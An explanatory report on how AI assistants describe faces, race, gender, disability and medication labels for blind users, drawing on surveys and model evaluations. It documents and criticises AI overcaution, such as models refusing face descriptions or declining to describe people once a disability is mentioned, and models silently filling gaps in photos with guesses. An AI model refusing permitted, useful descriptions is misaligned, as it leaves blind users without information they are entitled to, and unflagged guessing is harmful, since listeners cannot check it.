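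One way to grant special permission is to approve a particular app by contract. When the woman sends the photo through Be My AI, the request reaches OpenAI with an API key, a code that identifies which customer's software sent it. OpenAI could apply looser settings to requests with that key, such as skipping a face filter, and the model would then describe the girl. The woman would not have to prove anything or know that the contract exists.

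Sighted people could also install the app unless it checked its users, but they would gain very little from hearing about a face they can already see. The more serious danger is a landlord or employer who wants to sort thousands of applicants by appearance, though an app that handles one photo at a time would be poorly suited to that. The contract could limit the number of photos and let OpenAI withdraw the permission after abuse.

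A contract also lets the developer pass conditions on to users. Buckley told Mosen that Be My Eyes had made its first testers agree not to use the tool in place of a white cane or guide dog. The app can offer a human volunteer when the model's answer is uncertain, which a general assistant usually cannot do.

The drawback is that users depend on two companies. Early on 26 October 2023, Michael took a photo and got a message that OpenAI had deactivated the account behind the app's key. Another tester found the app working again a little over three hours later, and nobody on AppleVis explained the failure. The outage was short, but users could do nothing about it. In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 45.4% of 194 app users called the app very important or essential.

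The dependence would remain even if the technology never failed. Under OpenAI's current policy, an exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. If the mother moved to a cheaper app, or one that worked better in her language, she could lose the description of her daughter. A small developer might not have the lawyers to negotiate an exception. Microsoft's 2022 exception had a similar effect, since it named only Microsoft's own app.

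A contract with an app also does not help blind people who use ChatGPT directly. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, studied eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT's live video feature. If the mother pointed that camera at her daughter, a contract that covered only Be My AI would not apply.

### Permission through the app's instructions

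A developer could instead let any app loosen the rule by describing its users in a hidden instruction, which the model would receive before the user's question. The mother's app might specify that its users are blind, and that the model should describe hair, expression and facial features but never guess a name.

Whether that works depends on how the developer ranks the rule. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions at five levels of authority:

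| Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI only |
| Developer | OpenAI; an app can replace OpenAI's defaults at this level |
| User | OpenAI, the app, or an explicit request from the user |
| Guideline | Any of these, even by implication from the context |

If the limit on describing faces is a guideline, the app's sentence is enough to lift it, and perhaps so is a remark from the mother that she uses a screen reader. Neither will help if the limit is a system rule. An instruction also cannot undo redaction.

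This approach requires almost nothing from a small developer, and the mother again doesn't have to prove anything. If OpenAI changes its policy, the developer can send the same sentence to a model from Google or Anthropic, although each company decides whether its own model will comply.

The weakness is that anyone can tell the model that their users are blind. The landlord's programmer could do so, then send it 5,000 applicants' photos in an afternoon. OpenAI conceded that a model reached through its developer service cannot detect whether there is a separate end user. OpenAI would have to catch the landlord by other means, such as noticing the volume of photos, and he might have finished by then.

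A blind person using ChatGPT could try the same thing by saying "I'm blind" in the conversation. That is far better than having no option, but she has to disclose her disability to get an answer, and the result may vary from day to day. Some users would never guess that saying so helps.

### Asking the user to prove blindness

A company could give the permission to individual users who prove their sight loss, rather than rely on anyone's word. A mother with sight loss, for example, would send a doctor's letter or a certificate of sight loss, the company would mark her account, and the model would describe her daughter in any of the company's products. The Model Spec of October 2025 left room for something like this because it allowed OpenAI to vary system rules with "characteristics of the user", though the example it gave was age.

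Checking that users are blind would keep out some impostors. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's million users are blind, and that the company only asks blind users to tick a box to say so. The 10,000 blind users would tick it truthfully. If 1% of the others ticked it falsely, they would add 9,900 accounts, so almost half of the accounts with the permission would belong to sighted people. These percentages are invented, but when blind people are a small share of users, even a low rate of lying among the others can produce more false claims than true ones.

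The harm from 9,900 false claims depends on what the box unlocks. They would be a disaster if it gave access to a database of strangers, but would do almost no harm if it only allowed descriptions of features such as freckles, because the people making them could have looked at the photo themselves.

The burden of providing proof would fall entirely on the people the permission is supposed to help. The mother would have to find a medical letter, photograph it without being able to see whether the page was in the frame, and send it to a technology company. Be My Eyes advised its users not to process sensitive personal information with Be My AI and to ask a trusted person instead. She might therefore need sighted help to qualify for a tool meant to let her manage without it.

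The company would also hold a list of disabled customers, which thieves or advertisers might want. A blindness organisation could reduce that risk by checking the letter and giving the person a code that shows the company only that they qualify. But many people with failing sight do not belong to such an organisation, and some who cannot see well enough to recognise a face still have too much vision to get a certificate. Someone who lost their sight last month may not have any paperwork. A marked account could work across one company's products, but it would not work at another company unless both accepted the same proof.

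### The same answer for everyone

The simplest design is to treat face description as low-risk and allow it for all users. A blind mother could ask ChatGPT or any other assistant what her daughter looks like in a photo, and it would describe the girl's freckles. If she asked who the other girl in the photo was, it would decline to name her. Nobody would need a contract or a certificate, and people who use general assistants would get the same answer as people who use special apps.

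A rule that covers all users also helps people who describe pictures for others. Troy pasted Be My AI's descriptions into his social media posts as captions, and Quinton Williams had it write versions with names for other blind people to read. A permission limited to blind users would exclude a sighted aunt who wants to caption a family photo for her blind niece.

A general rule allowing face description would not entirely remove users' dependence on AI companies, since a company can change a general rule as easily as a special permission. But users could move between companies more freely if several had similar rules. The tester LaBoheme wrote in September 2023 that Alibaba's AI already mentioned both describing faces and helping visually impaired people. Another tester, Zachary, hoped for open models that would run on a phone. An app with such a model would not need OpenAI's permission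 to describe anyone, but unfortunately a landlord could also use one without permission.

### Which answers need an exception

The argument for exceptions is that a refusal harms someone more when she cannot look for herself. If a looser rule carries any risk, it makes sense to accept that risk first for the people who gain most. An app built for blind people also gives the AI developer better evidence about who the users are than a passing remark in a chat does, and the developer can hold the app's maker responsible under a contract.

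Supporters of one rule for all can accept that whole argument and still object to making blind people apply for ordinary information. Everyone else who has the photo can see the girl's freckles. If describing them is harmless when her mother asks through Be My AI, it is hard to see why it becomes dangerous through ChatGPT. A special permission may even make the default worse, because the developer hears fewer complaints about the remaining refusals once the best-organised blind users have their exception.

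People who want strict limits can reply that mistakes and scale matter more than what one person could see in one photo. In 2023, OpenAI feared that its model would invent names and make inappropriate remarks, and a blind listener may not be able to catch these errors. A general assistant also processes far more faces than a specialist app, so a lawsuit with damages counted per person could cost its maker much more. They can also object that the photographed person, who may be a child or a passer-by, has not consented.

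These are good reasons to withhold names and to be careful with automated judgements about large numbers of people, but not to refuse the mother. The model can describe the girl's smile without saying she is happy, and can say it is unsure when the picture is dark. A developer worried about the landlord can look for thousands of similar requests from one account, which would catch him whether or not he claimed to be blind. The legal risk is harder to dismiss, but it varies by place, and even Be My Eyes' cautious response to it covered only Illinois.

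For plain face description, one looser rule for everyone is better than exceptions for blind users. Exceptions make more sense for answers that would do real damage if anyone could get them in bulk. In those cases, a contract with an app is usually better than asking users to prove they are blind, because the company bears most of the burden. But the contract should be open to more than one app on published terms. Otherwise, a single supplier will decide who may describe people to blind users.

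### Blindness organisations

The organisations' best-documented role in 2023 was as advisers. Mosen wrote that Be My Eyes and OpenAI were working closely with the National Federation of the Blind to shape the product, but he did not say what rule on faces the federation wanted. In his speech to the federation, printed in its magazine Braille Monitor (2024), Buckley described his company's responsibility to blind people as "safety, efficacy, and choice", a phrase that fits any of the four designs.

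On Lane's thread, a commenter called Bingo Little was about to give a UNESCO conference a paper on how the law might resolve the problem of faces in photos. Lane offered to introduce the commenter to the company's legal officer.

Mosen proposed that each description carry a confidence rating and that developers train the model to be conservative rather than guess. He was writing mainly about errors that could endanger health, such as a misidentified medicine. In his article for Vision Ireland, Redmond treated the conflict between face description and strangers' privacy as unsettled.

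## Describing race, gender and disability to blind users

A developer that lets its model describe faces still has to decide what the model should say about race, gender and disability. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse most questions about these traits. Researchers had already asked blind people what they wanted to hear about the people in pictures, and the answers conflicted.

### What blind people wanted to know

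Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people in the United States, aged 18 to 67, for *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020). The title comes from a woman who was tired of Facebook's automatic captions. One caption had listed a person, shoes and trees, and she wondered whether the person was wearing anything else.

Each interview lasted between 75 minutes and two hours. Participants opened websites and apps on their own phones and explained what they would want each picture's description to include. The researchers asked about seven kinds of source, such as news sites, online shops, employers' websites and dating sites.

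In a study by Stangl and colleagues, at least one participant wanted to know people's gender on five of the seven image sources, and the same was true of race. Participants wanted hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour on only one. The researchers recorded the range of wishes but not how many people held each one, so we can't tell from the study how common they were. The answers about dating sites were also hypothetical, since no participant had ever visited one.

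Their reasons were often practical. One woman wanted news photos to mention race so that she could notice racial profiling by the press. A man looking at a company's website wanted to know whether the board was "a bunch of white guys".

Participants disagreed about when a description should mention race. Some thought race should be mentioned only with stories about social justice or culture. Others wanted it mentioned whenever a sighted person could see it. Still others doubted that anyone could determine a person's race from a picture, and thought that perhaps only the person shown could say.

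### Blind people whom others misdescribe

In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who depended on image descriptions and had reason to fear wrong ones. Seventeen were people of colour, 11 were transgender or non-binary, and three were both. Bennett, who is blind, found them largely through leaders of activist groups, so they had probably thought more than most blind people about how race, gender and disability should be described.

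Nineteen participants knew that other people had got their race or gender wrong, and 13 said this had affected them badly. Nine of the 11 transgender and non-binary participants reported being badly affected, but only four of the 17 people of colour did. Other blind people made some of these mistakes. Sophie, who is Indian, said blind acquaintances regularly assumed from her voice that she was white.

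The participants still wanted to know what others looked like. Nineteen thought knowing this mattered when a conversation was about identity. Blue, who is Black and deafblind, once argued online with a Black activist who told him he was talking to her like a typical man. He hadn't known she was a woman. Sophie learned late that a colleague was Black, and regretted that they hadn't talked earlier about their experiences at work. Sasqya wanted to know whether the models in advertisements for hair products had wavy, frizzy hair like hers.

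Eleven participants often wondered about people's appearance, and ten of them generally felt embarrassed to ask. An app that answered their questions could spare them that embarrassment.

They disclosed much less about themselves. Of the 22 who posted photos at least monthly, 21 wrote descriptions, but only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities, and not in every description. Most assumed their friends already knew. Sophie also worried that written descriptions emphasize appearance more than looking at the photo would, because a sighted viewer may notice something else first.

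Many participants had tried Seeing AI's guesses about age and gender, some of them as a party game. It had described Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a happy 35-year-old woman in one photo and a happy 50-year-old man in another. Tracey did not find such mistakes funny, and expected to have to correct a wrong label on every photo uploaded to Facebook.

Bennett and colleagues then asked participants to weigh better access against the risk of biased descriptions. Six wanted companies to release AI descriptions of race, gender and disability, nine wanted them to wait for improvements, and ten doubted that AI should do this. The researchers agreed with the cautious majority and proposed software to help people write descriptions instead, which would have left blind users waiting for volunteers. Twenty-four of the 25 participants frequently skipped pictures without descriptions, and in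 2019 only about 0.1% of images on Twitter had one.

Taylor, another participant, observed that two people who look the same may differ in gender, race and disability, so more accurate models would reduce errors but not eliminate them. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) sets blind people's need for access against a further objection, that sorting people into races and genders, even correctly, treats these categories as fixed essences.

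### One photograph, six rules

Bennett and colleagues illustrate word choice with a photograph of Leila, a Black, disabled, non-binary person walking down a street with a cane. The table adapts their example and extends it to other rules.

| Rule | Resulting description |
|---|---|
| Leave traits out | A person in a face mask, jacket and shorts walks down a street. |
| Guess from appearance | A Black man in a face mask walks down a street with a cane. |
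| Describe visible features | A person with darker skin, a short mohawk and glasses walks down a street, one hand on a cane. |
| Use the person's own terms | A Black, disabled, non-binary person walks down a street with a cane. |
| Name a trait only when it matters | For a friend: "Leila is out for a walk." For an article on disability and race: "Leila, who is Black and disabled, walks down a street." |
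| Let the listener choose | A person walks down a street. If asked about gender: "I can't tell from the photo. The person has a short mohawk and is wearing a jacket and shorts." |

The guess gets Leila's race right and gender wrong, and a blind listener can't tell from the sentence which part to doubt. Leaving traits out avoids the mistake, but the listener then knows less than people who can see the picture.

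When a describer cannot check how someone identifies, 24 of Bennett's 25 participants preferred descriptions of visible features. For example, a cane is visible in a picture, but "disabled" is an inference that would be wrong if the person using the cane had a sprained ankle. A listener who hears about the cane can draw her own conclusion, as a sighted person would.

However, visible features can be a poor substitute for the information people want. The man who was curious about the company's board would have to listen to a description of every director's skin tone and work out the answer himself. Hoang, one of Bennett's participants, asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Others feared that ranking people as light or dark would encourage prejudice against darker skin. Two participants thought that if a sighted describer makes assumptions about identity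 anyway, blind people should hear them.

The rule also has to apply to everyone. If an app mentions skin tone only when it is dark, listeners will learn to assume that everyone else is white, an assumption some participants were already trying to correct.

Participants always preferred to be described in their own terms when the describer could learn them. A model can use those terms if a caption or profile supplies them, but a live view of a street has neither. Even when a profile includes a term, the person may not want it repeated elsewhere. Some participants had not made their gender public and wanted to control who could read which description. An app that copied a word from one setting into another could reveal their gender to people they had not told.

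Naming a trait only when it matters requires someone to decide when that is, but a model often receives a photo without the reason for the question. Kai spent a long time searching blogs and websites to find out whether a business owner was a Black woman, because she wanted to buy from one. A describer who saw only the owner's portrait would have had no reason to think her race relevant.

Letting users choose when to hear about a trait solves that problem, and it has become much easier now that they can ask follow-up questions. Some of Stangl's participants already wanted descriptions on demand in 2020. But the model still needs a rule for how to word its answer, and the person in the photo has no say. Twenty-four of Bennett's participants thought people should control how AI describes them and be able to opt out, which is feasible on a social network but hardly for passers-by on the street.

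The best approach is probably for the model to keep its first description short and give visible features when the user asks. It would use a person's own terms if they accompany the picture, and state when the picture is not enough to answer the question. This fits the European Commission's view of biometric categorisation, which allows sorting by skin colour but not inferring race.

### The resolution on self-description

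Some blind people find they hear too much about appearance. At some meetings, speakers begin by describing themselves for people who cannot see them. Three of Bennett's participants did this at disability events and considered it part of basic access.

In July 2026 the American Council of the Blind, a membership organisation, considered a resolution against the more elaborate versions of this practice. The resolution, in the council's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), criticised a "well-intentioned but misguided trend" of unsolicited, highly detailed descriptions of clothing, hair and other inessential physical traits. It argued that these overload listeners and can take the place of more useful access, such as a description of the charts on the screen. Under the resolution, the council's Audio Description Project would have written standards for live description, and the council would have campaigned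 for employers and universities to adopt them.

The resolution failed. The council's record includes neither a vote count nor reasons, so the result does not show that members like self-description. Some may have agreed with the complaint but objected to the campaign.

The text doesn't mention race, gender or disability, and it leaves open whether they count as inessential. The drafters did criticize descriptions of hair and clothing, which are the details that the visible-features rule supplies. Their criticism is a good reason for an app to keep its first description short, but not to refuse a question, because they objected to descriptions nobody had requested. A whole audience has to listen to a speaker's self-description, while only the person who asked hears an app's answer.

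### How well models describe these traits

Whichever rule a developer chooses, the model has to identify the features correctly, and face-analysis software had a poor record of doing so. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the best-known test, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), in which commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women.

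Newer models do much better on gender when the person is clearly visible. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models on two collections of videos of volunteers. All of them identified gender correctly for at least 94% of people in both collections, except Microsoft's Phi-4, which fell to 49% on one. On the other collection, Gemini was wrong about roughly seven of 120 women (94.2% correct) and one of 120 men (99.2% correct). The test allowed only two genders, so it could not measure how the models would treat someone like Leila.

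Skin tone was a bigger problem, which matters because the visible-features rule depends on it. Elobaid used a six-step scale and accepted any answer within one step of the label. Gemini was right about 90% of the time on one collection and 88% on the other, while the small models were right between 43% and 54% of the time. For people with the two darkest skin types, Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni were right at most 5% of the time. Because answers one step off counted as correct, every wrong answer about these people must have described them as lighter than they were. A blind user of such a model could hear that a dark-skinned colleague has light or medium skin.

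Gender is also harder to describe when the picture gives few clues. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations and had a person remove any with visible signs of gender. When they asked four open models what the person in each picture was doing, three almost always used neutral words. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male.

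The researchers then asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. The models called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. They called babysitters male in 72% to 97% of pictures. No mostly male occupation received a majority of female guesses.

A blind user could easily trigger this bias by asking for a best guess, which one diary participant wanted. "Probably a man" would be a bad answer if the model gives it for nearly every obscured figure. A better answer would be that the picture does not show the person's gender.

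The models had gender associations despite their neutral wording. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of each picture with words such as "man" and "woman". For babysitters, these representations sometimes leaned female even though the final guess was male. Across the models, female associations peaked partway through processing and weakened before the answer, while male associations grew stronger. Training a model to say "person" can therefore leave in place a bias that reappears when somebody rephrases the question.

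Models used in real products make similar mistakes. In *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, Glazko and Mankoff (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini and Be My AI a photo of a non-binary, autistic colleague in a gender-neutral suit. The tools mostly described the colleague as a woman. Only Gemini used neutral terms, and it dropped them in later answers. None mentioned autism, which was not visible in the photo. Glazko and Mankoff count this omission as a failure of representation, but a model that guessed autism from the photo would have been stereotyping.

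When the researchers added their colleague's own terms to the picture, most descriptions used them. Some of the stories and biographies that the tools then wrote used clichés, such as a career in diversity consulting. The test used only one photo, so it can show that these errors occur and that a person's own terms can correct them, but not how often either happens.

Naming a disability can also distort the rest of a description. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, gave 15 models 200 synthetic pictures of people in everyday situations. They asked for a plain description of each picture, then asked nine more times about the same picture, each time adding that the person might have a particular kind of disability. In the paper's example, a person working at a tidy desk became "seemingly withdrawn and tense" once the request mentioned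 a mental health disorder.

Mentioning a disability led Gemini 2.5 Flash to add unsupported speculation in 41% of cases, and Google's small Gemma 3 model in 94%. The models speculated most about white men and kept most closely to the visible facts about Black women, so this unequal treatment gave Black women the more accurate descriptions on this measure. Another AI model judged the answers, and people with disabilities checked a sample.

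These pictures contained no canes or wheelchairs, so the study does not show how models describe visible disabilities. It is more relevant to a blind person who sends a selfie and mentions being blind, perhaps to explain why she needs the description. When a request mentioned a vision impairment, models responded with speculation roughly 40% of the time.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

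### What a refusal leaves to the listener

Refusing to name traits does prevent some harm. Tracey would not have to correct a wrong gender if the software never stated one, and a landlord would find it harder to sort applicants by race. Models may also be more accurate when they can decline difficult cases. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested language models that inferred gender and race from names, without photographs. Every change in wording that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the names the models labeled.

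Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious model answers 60 of 100 questions about gender and gets 57 right, while a bolder one answers all 100 and gets 85 right. The bolder model gives 28 more correct answers but also 12 more wrong ones. A sighted user could catch many of those 12 by looking at the picture. For a blind user, the cautious model may well be better if it declines because the picture is unclear. A ban on all questions about gender would also withhold the cautious model's 57 correct answers.

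An AI's refusal to describe someone does not stop the listener from forming an impression. Bennett's participants listened for voices and turns of phrase that they associated with particular races or genders, and they knew they were relying on stereotypes. Sophie's acquaintances had assumed she was white without using any software, and a description of her skin and hair might have corrected them.

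Refusals can also disproportionately affect the people they are supposed to protect. In tests by Panda and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely speculated about disability, but when a request mentioned a disability, it partly or wholly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. Across all the models, these refusals were much more common for developmental and mental health conditions than for impaired vision or hearing. A user who asked what a friend with a developmental disability was wearing could get less help than if the user had not mentioned the disability.

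The researchers then added an instruction to discourage speculation. Gemini's rate of unsupported inference fell from 41% to about 1%, and it no longer declined to describe people. GPT-4o still declined in 41% of cases.

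## Reading medication labels aloud

Misreading a dose can put a blind user in hospital, a more serious harm than the embarrassment that a wrong description of a face may cause. In 2023 Be My Eyes warned its testers not to rely on Be My AI for health and safety matters, including reading prescriptions and checking ingredients for allergens. According to OpenAI's system card, the app also let users switch immediately from the AI to a human volunteer, who could check an answer or take over when the AI failed.

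Be My Eyes still answers "No" on its help page when asked whether it is safe to rely on Be My AI for medicine bottles, and tells users not to use it to read dosages.

Many blind and low-vision people use AI to read medication labels anyway. For *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), Garg, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who regularly used AI to describe images. Thirty-nine (45%) said they would usually or almost always rely on AI for this, although 46 leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Embarrassment may explain some of this reliance on AI, since 48 preferred it when personal privacy mattered most.

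### Four requests about one bottle

A blind or low-vision user with a bottle of tablets could ask an AI for at least four kinds of help, and a general warning about medicines applies to all of them.

| Request | What the answer depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the printed text | The photo | "What does this label say?" |
| Identify a loose pill | The photo, and knowledge of what thousands of pills look like | "Which tablet did I drop?" |
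| Explain the dose | The text, and some general medical knowledge | "Does 'twice daily' mean every 12 hours?" |
| Advise whether to take it | Her health, her other medicines and what she has already taken today | "Can I take this with ibuprofen?" |

A sighted neighbour with no medical training can read a medication label to a blind or low-vision person. The correct wording is printed on the bottle, so anyone who can see it can check what the AI said.

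A loose pill is harder to identify because it may carry only a few stamped characters. *Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images* (2024) reported that ChatGPT-4 identified pills accurately from photos that users took themselves, but did worse when the stamp was hard to read. The researchers wanted it to get better at telling apart medicines with similar stamps, and recommended using it only under a health professional's supervision.

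A writer for DHInsights reported missing one dose after several chatbots disagreed about a pill. The writer took the pill back to the pharmacy, where the pharmacist compared it with the stock bottle and confirmed that it was citalopram 40 mg, as the label said.

Advice about whether to take a medicine depends on facts that no photo contains. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4V was not fit to perform "any medical function" or to replace professional advice. That is a good reason to refuse to say whether someone should take ibuprofen, or to refer them to a pharmacist, but a much weaker reason to refuse to read out "take one tablet daily", although a mistake in reading the label could do just as much harm.

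### How a model misreads a label

A pharmacy label usually wraps around the bottle, so one photo shows only part of it and squeezes the letters near the edges. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which two older tools, the Seeing AI app and the OrCam wearable reader, read every word of flat printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

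Newer models seem to have less trouble with curved labels, at least when the print is large. When Garg and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on good photos of household products, it named 98.8% of the products with rounded labels and 98.3% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. But a product's name is usually in big letters on the front, while dosing instructions are in small print that runs around the side. One person in their survey complained that AI would not read all the instructions on eye-drop bottles.

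An AI can read every visible word on a medication label correctly and still mislead the patient if some of the instructions are outside the photo. If the photo shows "take one tablet" but the words "every other day" are around the side of the bottle, a patient who takes one tablet every day will get twice the right dose.

The AI can also join text that should be separate. OpenAI reported that GPT-4V occasionally combined two nearby pieces of text in a scientific diagram. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a more dangerous case. A prescription listed two drugs, and the text-reading software put the dosing lines for both after the second drug. A listener could hear the first drug's instructions as if they applied to the second.

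A plausible invention is the hardest error to notice. A vision-language model has learned which words tend to go together, so it can fill a gap in a photo with something likely. For *Shifted Reality* (2024), Agarwal and Mowar gave GPT-4V altered copies of photos taken by blind people. When they cropped the calorie count off a picture of a juice bottle, the model still answered, correctly, that the drink had 50 calories per serving, but it did not indicate that the figure came from outside the photo. With blurred pictures, GPT-4V did indicate when it was unsure. They tested only 8 images for cropping and 16 for each of the other changes, and did not calculate an error rate.

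Such guesses can also be wrong. Garg and colleagues showed four models a photo of a box of Sprite Zero with the word "Sprite" partly out of frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three called it Pepsi. If the strength on a medicine label were partly hidden, a model could make the same kind of error and report the most common strength instead of the actual one.

### How often models get it wrong

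Nobody appears to have published how often current AI assistants misread doses in blind people's photos of medicine bottles. The closest studies cover either text of all kinds or product names.

In their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted 156 questions that asked GPT-4o to read text or graphics and could be answered from the photo. The model gave 54 answers with false information and 64 that were correct or partly correct, so 46% of these 118 answers contained something false. It declined 28 questions and gave no relevant reply to the other 10. The errors included reading a 200 mg dose as 100 mg, or the reverse, which a listener is unlikely to notice. However, the questions also covered things like recipes and letters, and the model dates from August 2024.

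Garg and colleagues measured a narrower task, product identification, using 1,859 photos that blind people had taken of products. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

| Condition of the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct | Llama 3.2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| One flaw, such as blur or bad framing | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% |
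| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% |

These figures are better evidence of whether an AI will confuse two medicines than of whether it will read a dose correctly. Garg and colleagues could not reliably check small print such as expiry dates and ingredients. They also left out photos that people could not recognise, so real use would include worse pictures. They cite an earlier analysis in which only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packages taken by blind people were legible. For the rest, an AI should say that it cannot read the label, but GPT-4o did not do this with unreadable text in the diary study.

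Newer models may well do better, but how the software prepares the photo can matter as much as the model. The developers of the on-device prescription reader tested it on 74 handwritten lines in November 2026. They had switched to a larger model, but most of the improvement came from correcting how the software cropped and rotated the image. That fix cut the share of wrong characters on prescription lines by about 37 percentage points. The developers designed several of the changes after studying the test images, so the gain on new prescriptions could be smaller.

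Users catch some mistakes because they know their own medicines. One of Garg's respondents heard the name of a drug they had never taken. Another phoned the pharmacy because a prescription seemed to be lasting too long. But more than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked an AI's description of a product with a sighted person, so there were probably more errors than they reported.

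### Warnings are better documented than refusals

In the published evidence, assistants answer questions about medicine labels more often than they refuse them. In *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, researchers gave the model photos of medicine packages in 2024. It recognised every medicine, explained how to take it, and stressed that users should follow a health professional's instructions.

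Diary participants also asked GPT-4o to identify medicines and confirm doses, and it read some medical labels aloud, including the participant's full name. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4o's 28 refusals to read text to content the model classed as sensitive, but they do not say how many of the 28 involved medicines. A refusal to read a label might therefore have come from a privacy rule about the patient's name rather than caution about the dose.

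Be My Eyes' help page says that Be My AI may ask for another picture if the first is poor, or suggest a volunteer. It does not say that the AI will refuse to read a medicine bottle. In its *Assessment of Audible Prescription Drug Labels* (2025), the Minnesota Department of Health told state legislators that apps such as Be My Eyes can read prescription labels, even on cylindrical containers.

No published test appears to measure how often the assistants of late 2026 refuse to read medication labels aloud. Some apps may refuse, especially if their hidden instructions mention medicines. The restriction documented so far is mostly a warning that many users ignore.

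### Comparing an answer with a refusal

Whether an AI should refuse to read labels depends on what people would do without it. In an invented example, 1,000 blind people each want to know what a label says. If the AI answers everyone, it misreads 10 labels. If it refuses, 700 people ask helpers, who misread 5 labels in 1,000. Another 200 delay the dose until they can find out, and 100 rely on memory, which is wrong 50 times in 1,000.

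| What happens | People | Errors | Delayed doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI answers | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| The AI refuses: a helper reads the label | 700 | 3.5 | 0 |
| The AI refuses: the dose waits | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The AI refuses: the person relies on memory | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Total if the AI refuses | 1,000 | 8.5 | 200 |

Refusing prevents 1.5 errors and causes 200 delays, or about 133 delays for each error prevented. That would be a poor trade for a medicine that people need on time, such as insulin, unless the errors were much more dangerous than the delays. Neither an error nor a delay matters much for a vitamin tablet.

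More than half of the errors after a refusal come from the 100 people who rely on memory. If 130 people relied on memory and 170 waited, refusing would cause 10 errors, as many as answering. If most users lived alone, so that 300 found a helper, 300 waited and 400 relied on memory, refusing would cause 21.5 errors, more than twice as many as answering. But if all 1,000 could reach a helper at once, refusing would cause only 5 errors and no delays, which is why the volunteer button matters so much to Be My Eyes' policy.

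The result also depends on the AI misreading only 1% of labels. In the diary study, GPT-4o gave false information in response to 35% of the text questions. If a model did as badly on medicine labels, refusing would be safer even if everyone then relied on memory, because memory would cause 50 errors and the model would cause 350.

Going without the information on a label can also cause harm. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Access to Drug Labels Survey Report*, an older survey, about 100 people described their trouble reading medicine information, and nearly all reported serious consequences, such as illness, emergency visits or extra expense. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, so the survey cannot show how common such harm is.

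A better policy is for the AI to read what it can and say exactly what it cannot. Suppose it reports 50 of the 1,000 labels as unreadable, including 7 of the 10 it would otherwise have misread. A second photo lets it read 40 of the 50, with the original 1% error rate. The people with the remaining 10 labels rely on helpers, waiting and memory in the same proportions as before. The total is about 3.5 errors and 2 delays, both lower than if the AI refused to read labels.

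This works only if the AI can identify which labels it is likely to misread. If it picked 50 labels at random, the number of errors would hardly change.

A second photo can make a large difference. All four models in Garg's study failed to identify a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of frame. Three of the four identified it in another photo that was still blurred and sideways but showed the whole letter. Most respondents already took two or three photos to get what they needed.

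Asking the AI again about the same photo is a much weaker check. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four popular chatbots could tell which way each letter E was facing on eye-test charts. Each chatbot was 96% to 100% consistent with itself, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. A chatbot that misreads a photo may therefore give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement among the chatbots was a much better guide to accuracy, so another company's chatbot may give a more useful second opinion.

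The AI also needs to explain how to fix the photo. Only six of Garg's 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo had failed. One respondent pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and have no idea how to correct a picture. "The dose runs off the right-hand side, so turn the bottle a little to the left" is more helpful than "the image is unclear".

### Talking and braille labels

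A talking label removes the need for a photo. In the most common American system, ScripTalk, a pharmacist stores the prescription details on a small radio tag and sticks it to the container. The patient holds a phone or a free reader next to the tag and hears the drug's name, dose and instructions. Blur and bad framing cannot cause errors, though a pharmacist could still put the wrong details on the tag.

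David Raistrick, president of En-Vision America, which makes ScripTalk, told Chain Drug Review that a study had shown the labels make blind and deafblind people much safer. The company has an interest in that result, but a large improvement is plausible for people who previously had no way to read the label.

The main problem with accessible medication labels is getting them. For its report *Prescription Drug Labels* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked pharmacy companies about talking, braille and large-print labels. Six of nine large chains could provide them, but some of the companies said that fewer than 1% of the prescriptions they dispensed had one.

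More recent figures from Minnesota suggest that supply is still uneven. About 40% of the 863 outpatient pharmacies that answered the Department of Health's survey in late 2024 provided talking labels. Of these 341 pharmacies, 127 were outside Minnesota, and most of those sent medicines by post. The other 214 all belonged to large chains or health care systems. About half of the state's licensed outpatient pharmacies did not respond, including many branches of large chains, so the true share could be higher or lower.

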